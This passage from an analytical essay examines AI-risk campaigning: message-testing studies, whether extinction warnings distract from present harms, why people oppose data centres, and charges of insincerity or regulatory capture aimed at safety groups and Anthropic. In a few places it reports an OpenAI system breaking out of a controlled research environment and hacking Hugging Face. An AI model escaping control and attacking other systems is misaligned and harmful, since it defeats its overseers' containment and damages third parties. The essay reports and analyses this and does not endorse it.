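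Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, addressed the same problem in *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* In its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the lab described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who campaign. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. It planned to split a sample into groups, have them consider different harms, and measure their intentions and concrete steps such as signing a petition.

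The trial involved 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. AI-enabled warfare also did well, according to the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. His *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* uses the trial to accuse campaigners of looking for whichever message works.

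These scores probably measure each harm relative to the strongest one, since the top theme scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, or that environmental harms moved seven times as many people. By the end of the trial, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a better measure of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it does not show which harm persuaded them.

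Jobs was the most effective theme in the United States and the environment was the most effective in Britain, but these results do not necessarily conflict, because the Seismic team did not test an environmental message. Its other strong theme, children, was not among the harms in the British trial either, although damage to relationships comes close. Extinction moved people least in both studies. Because they used different methods in different countries, this is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor opening message for a mass campaign. Both studies took place before the OpenAI hacking incident of July 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

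As further support, the Forum post contrasts the turnout at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 people who signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the campaigns had very different targets. The Pennsylvanians could stop the project by persuading local officials, who have no power to stop superintelligence. Some of the apparent indifference to extinction may be doubt that signing anything would help.

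### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics who focus on the harms AI already causes have a different objection to talk of extinction. They argue that it distracts people from those harms (the distraction hypothesis). If it were true, the camps in a broad coalition would damage one another just by speaking in public.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and they wanted to settle an argument between researchers rather than design a campaign. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants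 read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every group.

As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should have fallen. The 0.12-point rise could be due to chance once the authors corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing.

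One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines about existential risk rated how much immediate harms would matter if they occurred 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the one in the second experiment was probably noise.

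Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read, though they expected both to be about equally serious if they happened. This helps explain how 70% of voters could call preventing extinction a global priority while so few campaign for it. People can accept that an event would be terrible, and even that governments should prevent it, while thinking it too unlikely to spend their own time on.

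The experiments tested what people think shortly after reading some headlines, but critics are often complaining about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets, so a grant for work on extinction may mean no grant for work on wrongful arrests, even if the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore encouraging for a coalition planning its leaflets and speeches, but they do not settle how its members should divide money or lawmakers' time.

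### Why people oppose data centres

Safety groups have found a mass movement if the crowds at data-centre meetings come because they fear AI, but crowds that come because of electricity bills may stop coming once someone else pays those bills.

Opposition to local data centres is widespread and has grown fast. In August 2026, three-quarters of 2,045 registered voters told the polling service Heatmap Pro that they would oppose a data centre near their home, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). A year earlier, four in ten were opposed, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*.

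Open-ended questions give the most useful evidence about people's reasons. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 71% opposed a data centre in their area, and an April web survey that asked people why. Opponents most often named the strain on resources. Their answers included water use (18%), energy consumption (18%) and higher utility bills (15%), according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Some cited a negative view of AI, but far more cited resources. Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts the Heatmap polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs".

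Other polls offered people a list of possible effects. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 American adults in January. Its table *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* shows that 39% thought data centres mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good. For home energy costs, the figures were 38% and 6%. But more people thought them good than bad for local jobs (25% against 15%) and local tax revenue (23% against 12%). Respondents were judging data centres as large buildings rather than as a threat to humanity, though Pew's five topics gave them little chance to mention such a threat.

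Survey trends also suggest that something other than growing fear of AI is turning people against local data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March 2026 to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adults that June and July. Meanwhile, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise, that share would probably have grown too. This evidence only covers people who changed their minds, and the 49% who were already opposed may have had different reasons.

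Many people would also accept a data centre under certain conditions. Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026) describes Americans as receptive to local data centres that run on wind and solar power. This result needs some caution because the pollsters were working for America Is All In, a climate coalition, and were recommending that same policy. POLITICO's *What do people know about data centers* found that most people who were open to a nearby data centre would pay extra for it, up to a limit of between $10 and $25 a month. These conditions concern energy sources and household bills, which would not matter to someone whose real objection was to superintelligence.

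Still, some complaints about data centres go beyond their local effects. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% cited rising energy bills and about half were concerned about the local environment, but 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). This last objection is about AI, though not about its safety. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far each of five factors, including "AI development", had influenced their view. Nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five had. People tend to select most of the items on such a list, so this shows that they consider AI relevant but not that it influenced their view.

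People who oppose data centres mainly cite bills, water and power, and to a lesser extent wider unease about AI. Polls cannot rule out that people who already distrust AI companies are quicker to blame them for a higher bill. Safety groups may be able to build on that distrust, but not everyone who opposes a data centre supports a pause.

### Several arguments at once

None of the three main studies compared the effect of hearing several arguments with that of hearing only one. The Seismic test compared messages with one another on each screen, the British trial compared harms, and Hoes and Gilardi showed each group only one kind of headline. Coalitions seldom present their arguments separately. At the London march, for example, people heard several on the same day.

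Results for single messages do not show how well a combination would work, partly because they do not identify which people each message moves. Suppose that out of 100 people, a message about jobs would bring 30 to a meeting, one about children 25 and one about extinction 10. If 22 of the 25 would also come for the sake of jobs, adding the message about children brings only three more people. If just two of the 10 would also come for the sake of jobs, adding extinction brings eight more, which makes it the better second message even though it is the weakest alone. The age differences in the Seismic test suggest that different themes reach different people, but average scores cannot show how much their audiences overlap.

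Hearing one argument can also change how people respond to another. A parent who joined a campaign because she was worried about chatbots may take extinction more seriously after hearing about it from people who share that worry, or she may decide that the campaign is run by cranks. A long list of dangers could make AI look like a serious problem, or make each danger look like padding. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading headlines about extinction did not reliably weaken concern about present harms, but their participants did not read headlines about both together.

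An experiment could settle much of this by randomly dividing people into four groups. One would read nothing, another about jobs, another about extinction and the last about both. Everyone would then see a real petition. Suppose 10% of the first group signed, 16% of those who read about jobs and 12% of those who read about extinction. The jobs argument would have added six points and the extinction argument two, so if the arguments had no effect on each other, 18% of the last group should sign. A higher figure would mean the arguments strengthen each other. If the figure fell between 16% and 18%, extinction would still be worth mentioning, but would add less than it does alone. If it fell below 16%, the coalition would do better to talk only about jobs. Researchers have run experiments on bundles of climate policies, but people may react differently to a bundle of policies than to a bundle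 of reasons for one policy.

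## The charge that campaigners use arguments they do not believe

Campaigners can use message tests to learn which argument works, then make that argument whether or not they believe it. Some critics of the AI campaigns think campaigners are already doing this.

### Ng's letter and Weiss-Blatt's articles

Andrew Ng made the charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch on 27 March 2026. He describes an "anti-AI coalition" that keeps looking for new arguments to slow AI down. He says its warnings of human extinction largely failed, and that it is now turning to warfare and the environment because a study found that those arguments work better. He expects a flood of such messages and thinks it has already begun.

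Ng's letter is milder than its title. He respects the "intellectual honesty" of anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He also takes the newer concerns seriously. He finds AI-enabled warfare alarming, calls job losses tragic, wants more work on AI's environmental impact and writes about children as a father. He objects to organisations that survey people to find which arguments will turn them against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians, companies and attention-seekers who spread those arguments. He fears that exaggeration will lead to bad laws, as he believes it did with nuclear power. He argues that oil companies stoked fear of reactors, and that air pollution from other fuels then caused millions of early deaths.

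Ng credits the newsletter *AI Panic* with alerting him to the British trial. A post there called the trial evidence of "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*. The newsletter's author, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, also wrote *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a hostile review of a documentary about AI. Since 2023 she has accused safety groups of manipulating the public. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises two of her early posts, about the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. Both groups had surveyed people to find the most persuasive warnings about extinction. "Dangerous AI" did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

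Neither critic sets the argument out formally, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Campaign groups test which messages move the public.
2. They adopt the messages that work.
3. They do not hold the concerns they voice.
4. Their claims therefore deserve less weight.

The argument depends on the third premise. Without it, the first two describe what a careful charity does before it prints a leaflet.

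### The evidence for each premise

The testers publish their work, so nobody disputes that the testing happens. In its appeal on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised to advise at least two major AI advocacy organisations on their messages and strategy, and to brief at least five large funders.

A more recent test shows how testers revise a message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the plan to start with people's current worries about AI, "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks, and finish with regulation. The firm rewrote the weak parts between rounds. Listeners had not accepted that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it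 did not feel dumber, so the second script called AI dehumanising instead. Conservatives had dismissed warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the firm replaced these with the story of the OpenAI system that broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, a change that had a sizeable effect.

It is less clear that campaigns adopt what works. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. The group was willing to change how it reached people, but it still warns of catastrophe, the theme that tests worst with the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI's team of three used that argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Message testing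 also cannot explain much of the opposition to data centres. The residents of Howell Township packed their planning meeting six months before the British trial took place.

The third premise has the least support. Testing messages is no sign of insincerity, because someone who worries about both jobs and extinction has good reason to find out which to mention first. The groups that Weiss-Blatt wrote about in 2023 were looking for better ways to express a sincere fear. The Engagious script is also hard to read as a disguise, because it openly includes the threat of AI to humans. Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a client who wanted only the rules could have left catastrophe out.

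Trippenbach and colleagues were equally open about hoping that campaigns on jobs and children would also lead to rules against catastrophic risks. They call a child's suicide one of the most tragic events possible, and nothing in their paper suggests that they don't mean it.

One piece of their advice deserves criticism. They explain that vivid stories, such as that of Adam Raine's death, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. Yet they recommend stories of this kind for raising AI's political profile "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that followed this advice could mislead people about the risk without saying anything untrue. Ng's complaint that campaigners are one-sided fits this case better than the charge that they are insincere.

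Ng also treats the coalition as though it were one person. He says he considers whether its position is consistent or whether it just promotes whatever will sway the public at the time. But if environmentalists talk about water, unions about jobs and safety groups about extinction, the coalition will seem to change its story even though every member has been saying the same thing for years. The test works better on a single organisation, such as one that tells parents its purpose is to protect children and tells donors it is to prevent extinction.

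Weiss-Blatt's best evidence of insincerity concerns appeals about global poverty rather than AI. In a 2024 article, she argued that effective altruism had used these appeals to attract people and then steered them towards AI risk, and she quoted the movement's own online forums. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only insofar as it raised visibility and brought people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, later recalled feeling that a careers adviser had a hidden agenda to push people into AI work.

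These quotations show that some influential people in the movement were willing to recruit for one cause by advertising another, so the suspicion has some basis. However, the quotations are about malaria nets rather than data centres, and most are about ten years old. Members also objected to the practice, and a 2019 guide to introducing people to the movement warned that newcomers could feel misled and advised mentioning a wide range of causes. The quotations do not show that a safety campaigner who talks about chatbots and children in 2026 is indifferent to children.

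### Four practices

Campaigners can use an argument that is not their main one in several ways, and some are more honest than others.

Campaigners can stress one of several concerns they sincerely hold. A campaigner who fears both unemployment and extinction may talk to a union about unemployment. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfed poverty if one took the arguments seriously, but that saving a life in a poor country was still good. Someone with those views can honestly raise money for malaria nets, as long as they would answer truthfully if a donor asked what they thought most important. It becomes deceptive if they keep quiet about their priorities because the donor would otherwise not give.

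Campaigners can give allies a platform at a rally without sharing their concerns, provided they don't pretend to share them. Joint letters are similar. Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt's review of that year, observes that many people who signed the 2023 pause letter did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. The letter listed several dangers, so a signatory who cared only about propaganda was not lying. But they did lend their name to a warning they thought mistaken, and readers who counted signatures would have overestimated how many experts feared for humanity.

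Campaigners can use a pretext, which means publicly voicing a concern they do not share to win support for an aim they hold on other grounds. Suppose a campaigner wants to slow down AI training but thinks data centres use a trivial amount of water. If she tells a town meeting that she is frightened for the river, she deceives people about her motives, even if all her figures are correct. She could avoid this by saying that residents have reason to ask about the river but that it is not why she came. Companies use pretexts too. Ng accuses firms that hired too many people during the pandemic of blaming AI for layoffs it had not caused.

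Finally, campaigners can repeat a claim they know is false. This is a lie about the facts, and a sincere motive does not excuse it. Lying is separate from using a pretext, since a lifelong environmentalist can lie about how much water a building uses and someone using water as a pretext can quote the right number. Proving a pretext takes evidence of what the speaker cares about, such as private messages or a loss of interest once the pretext stops being useful, but a lie requires evidence of what they knew. Someone who repeats a false figure in good faith has made a mistake, though that is a weaker excuse if they refuse to check it.

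### Data-centre water use

Water is a good test of this charge because people often complain about AI's water use and sometimes cite badly wrong figures. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, warns in the documentary that people may be at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a key water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

Weiss-Blatt also cites Washington Post figures for Maricopa County, Arizona, where drought has made water a sensitive subject. The county's data centres used about 905 million gallons in a recent year, while its golf courses used 29 billion. The data centres' share was about 0.1% of the county's total water use, and about 3% of the amount used by golf courses.

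AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, part of a guide for people who want to restrict data centres, describes a single data centre as using as much water as a city of 50,000 people. Its source is a 2022 web page from a company that makes sensors. If each person used about 100 gallons a day, such a city would use about 1.8 billion gallons a year, twice as much as all of Maricopa County's data centres combined. An exceptionally large and water-intensive data centre might use that much, but *The Problem of Data Centers* does not present the figure as an extreme case.

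The reassuring figures also have limits. AI Now notes that projections rarely include the water used in construction or in supplying a data centre's energy, and the comparison with golf courses probably leaves these out too. Weiss-Blatt quotes a claim that most of the water returns to its source unchanged, but that depends on the cooling system, since closed-loop systems reuse their water and evaporative ones lose it to the air. Ng argues that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, but an efficient one can still use more water than a small town can spare.

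County averages also hide local problems. Suppose a town of 5,000 people uses 500,000 gallons a day, and a new data centre needs the same amount. Demand on the town's wells and pipes would double, but the state's statistics would hardly change. AI Now cites reporting that companies are building more data centres in places where water is already scarce. Construction can also do damage. Masley criticises a widely read headline that led readers to blame a data centre's everyday "guzzling" for its neighbours' dry taps, when the story was about its construction. If the construction did cut off the neighbours' water, it harmed them, but limits on cooling water would not have prevented that.

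Some local harm is unrelated to water. AI Now reports that xAI ran 35 gas turbines in the Boxtown neighbourhood of Memphis without pollution controls or adequate permits, and that people nearby found it hard to breathe.

Most people who raise concerns about water at planning meetings live nearby and would have to drink it. They may have a number wrong, but they are not lying or using water as a pretext. The same goes for Lindsay Nikole, who signed the Team Human pledge out of concern for the environment. AI Now opposes data centres on many grounds and recommends rules on their water use, so its concern looks sincere. Its comparison with a city is careless, but would be dishonest only if its staff knew how unrepresentative it was. Hao made a huge mistake, but she corrected it, which is evidence against deliberate deception.

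PauseAI marched in London beside people who worried about water, which amounts to giving allies a platform. The Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends leading with nearer harms is harder to judge. It describes residents as fighting projects "they believe will drain water", which leaves the claim to them. But it also advises that "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." That advice could lead to pretexts if safety campaigners began to present the residents' worries as their own. They have a reason to do so, since environmental harms came first in the British trial and extinction came last. However, neither Ng nor Weiss-Blatt identifies a safety campaigner who has done this with water.

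### The dispute among advocates

Safety campaigners disagree about how far to go to attract allies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI defends a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". She counts artists, actors, diplomats, climate activists and opponents of deepfakes among its supporters. She says openly that she and most PauseAI leaders fear existential risk most, so she is not using the other concerns as a pretext. She thinks members don't need to argue over which harm matters most, because a pause on more powerful models would help with all of them.

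This is only partly true. A pause would not stop people from making deepfakes with existing models. It also would not compensate artists for work that companies have already copied, and an honest coalition would have to tell artists that.

Another supporter of PauseAI thought its leaders could attract a broad following and stay honest by saying they cared mostly about existential risk but wanted to work with artists who had lost income. The same supporter argued that, before Covid, an "emotional, epistemically questionable mass movement" for pandemic preparedness would probably have been very helpful. This argument puts a movement's results ahead of its accuracy, which is what Ng fears, though it does not propose lying.

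Phil Hazelden, the programmer who disliked most of the speeches in London, worried about what his presence would appear to support. He thinks AI will kill everyone if companies reach superintelligence, but is otherwise optimistic about the technology and thinks worries about its water use are foolish. He heard one speaker object to data centres running on nuclear power and another person say that Anthropic had given in to the US government, on the day the defence secretary penalised the company. To him the march felt like a generic protest against big technology companies. He still thinks groups with deep disagreements should cooperate where their interests overlap, but he did not feel the other groups were cooperating with him. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that more people had come, with little dilution of the message.

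Hazelden's placard carried a message he agreed with, so he was not misrepresenting his own views. He was troubled that a crowd sends a single message to people who see it on the news, and that he could not control that message. He said he would feel better about having gone if journalists reported that the march was about extinction.

A different PauseAI volunteer stopped emphasising nearer harms because they had not brought in recruits. He had expected people who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year he concluded that the group should put extinction at the front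 of everything it did. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care.

His experience is consistent with the message tests, since the artists may have been willing to act on copyright but not to join a group whose name and leaders were associated with another cause. If so, pretexts would be less useful than critics assume, because recruits soon learn an organisation's real purpose. But this is one volunteer's recollection, and a group with better contacts among artists might have had more success.

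Masley objects to bad statistics even when they help the cause. He argues that people who worry about existential risk are already asking others to believe something extraordinary, so they would lose credibility they need if they were caught misleading anyone about something as easy to check as water use. If they use tricks because the stakes are high, opponents who think the stakes are equally high can do the same, and the public will have no way to tell who is right. He also expects false claims to attract people who don't check claims, and a movement that has to make difficult judgements under uncertainty would be poorly served by such members.

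He also objects to the water argument in particular. People who believe that every question to a chatbot wastes a bottle of water tend to conclude that AI is a useless extravagance, and some refuse to try it, so they never see how quickly the models are improving. Masley considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. Campaigners who make a false claim about water could therefore win a vote against a data centre while making people less likely to believe that AI could cause extinction.

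Masley writes that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group uses these statistics to persuade people. Most of the groups he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the water claims if someone asks, and nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has asked him to keep quiet. He has followed the subject closely for a year and a half, so he would probably have noticed a large campaign. But he is vouching for a movement he belongs to, and he could easily have missed a local leaflet. He suggests that many other opponents of AI know that data centres make useful political enemies and don't mind whether the claims about them are true. He does not name these people or explain how he knows what they believe, and Ng's charge has the same weakness.

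## Charges that money, ideology or outside interests drive the campaigns

Ng suspects campaigners of voicing concerns they do not hold. Other critics accept that many campaigners mean what they say, but ask who pays them and who will profit if they win. Even a sincere campaigner can be useful to a company that wants its competitors regulated.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle developed the best-known theory of such alliances. In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, many of them already knew quite a bit, and the industries they regulated did not always oppose costly rules. Some industries feared that he would get rid of the rules.

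Yandle explained this in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the laws because they shut down legal competition for a day. The two groups do not have to cooperate or even meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers collect the profits. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often when the public has a real worry and the "solution" happens to move money from one group to another.

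The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it does not show that the rule is bad. Closing bars on Sundays might reduce drunkenness even if it makes bootleggers richer. The details of the rule matter too, because a law that also stopped illegal sales would ruin the bootleggers. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by an economist who had worked in several administrations, applies it to deregulation as well. An AI company that wants fewer rules can point to struggling start-ups or the race with China, and people who sincerely worry about those things are then its Baptists.

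Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay for the firm's website, a16z. He counted people who sincerely fear AI as Baptists, and warned that bootleggers would use them as cover to win protection from competition. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks later grew much larger.

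Andreessen also stretched Yandle's bootlegger theory by writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule, whereas a researcher with a grant to study AI risk profits from people's worry about it. She might lose the grant if a pause ended the worry. If any financial stake is enough to make someone a bootlegger, Andreessen is one too, since his firm invests in AI companies that regulation could slow. He conceded that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments should be judged on their merits, though the same essay compares the AI safety movement to an apocalyptic cult.

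### Whether Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors

The most prominent charge of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who found the attack "perplexing".

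The dispute was mostly about SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

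A rule that costs every company the same amount can protect a large company from smaller competitors. Suppose that obeying a law costs each company $5 million a year. Anthropic, which by August 2026 was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 10%, which might keep it out of the market, but the exemption removes that cost. A rival with revenue of $600 million would still pay about 0.8%, roughly a hundred times Anthropic's share. Amodei's reply therefore answers the charge about start-ups better than it answers a charge about medium-sized competitors.

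Complying with these laws probably costs companies little. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a similar Illinois law, which adds outside audits, as "not a particularly burdensome bill" and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A law that is easy to comply with would do little to hold back competitors, but Anthropic also gave up little by supporting it, so its support is only weak evidence of public spirit.

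Anthropic was also less keen on stricter rules than one would expect if Sacks's theory were right. Amodei told KQED that the company had mixed feelings about California's previous safety bill, which the governor vetoed, because its precise testing requirements would soon have gone out of date. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with compliance work would have had reason to like those requirements. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a more recent dispute between Anthropic and other large developers over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The large companies would have less reason to disagree if such rules protected all of them from newcomers.

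Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. Another guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow down leading developers, including itself, and give smaller ones an advantage, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. That argument is about the effects of regulation, so its merit does not depend on Amodei's motives.

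The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot take them back after release, so a rule requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would burden those developers much more than Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models but address their particular risks. Whether those rules would protect Anthropic depends on how Congress writes them.

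### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates complained that the draft was too weak, though if Sacks was right, it should have been full of demanding rules that only a rich company could meet.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would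 check companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that also requires outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators under Anthropic's bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. When deciding whether to block a model, the court would have to consider the harm to its developer and users, but the draft did not mention the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed available. Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, and Anthropic's would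 also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim did prefer some of the draft's provisions, including those on company security, escaped models and AI systems that automate AI research, to the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that members of Congress had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his answer at length. Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. The published proposals, which accompany Anthropic's *Policy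 on the AI Exponential*, call for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The draft bill provided for that authority but made it hard to use.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft reveals little about his own motives, but it is still evidence about the company, which had chosen to circulate it.

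The draft counts against Sacks's version of the charge, because self-certified evaluators and a reluctant court would not keep any competitor out of the market. It better fits another kind of regulatory capture, in which a company makes sure that the regulator has little power over it. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable government. That fear had some basis, since the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June. Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first. It is difficult to infer a motive from the text, because someone who sincerely worried about presidents abusing their power might also want a judge to decide. Whatever the motive, OpenAI and Google would have had the same protection.

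### Whether extinction warnings are advertising

Critics on the left and elsewhere accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful and to draw attention away from the harm those products already do. Brian Merchant argued in 2023 that OpenAI did not need to worry about scaring off customers, because fearsome power was what it was selling. Weiss-Blatt quoted him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* alongside alarming remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

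Ryan Calo, a law professor who knew many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, wrote in Undark that he thought most of them were sincere. But he also thought companies would find it much cheaper to discuss a distant catastrophe than to fix biased systems, limit surveillance or compensate people for lost jobs. He added that businesses and governments would fear being left behind if they believed AI was powerful enough to end humanity. Calo found it telling that OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed the statement and also warned that the company might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome.

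Some of Calo's expectations have not held up. He saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to one that could get around every attempt to contain it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. He also expected that action against extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and some donations. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Stopping training is expensive, so publicity seems an unlikely motive, although OpenAI was responding to an actual break-in rather than a warning about the future.

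Investors also disagree with the idea that fear is good for business. Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and contributed to opposition to data centres. Amodei denied being the main cause and blamed a "crisis of trust" that arose because AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Merchant and Baker might both be partly right, since a frightening speech could impress investors and alienate voters. But neither Merchant nor Calo showed that a company chose its warnings to help sales; they inferred that motive from who might benefit.

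The charge also applies only to people with something to sell. PauseAI does not offer a chatbot, and a successful pause would leave AI companies with fewer new products to advertise. As for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can worry about extinction without forgetting present harms. Calo's concern that money and political attention are limited is harder to answer, and raises the question of who funds the campaigns.

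### Donors linked to effective altruism

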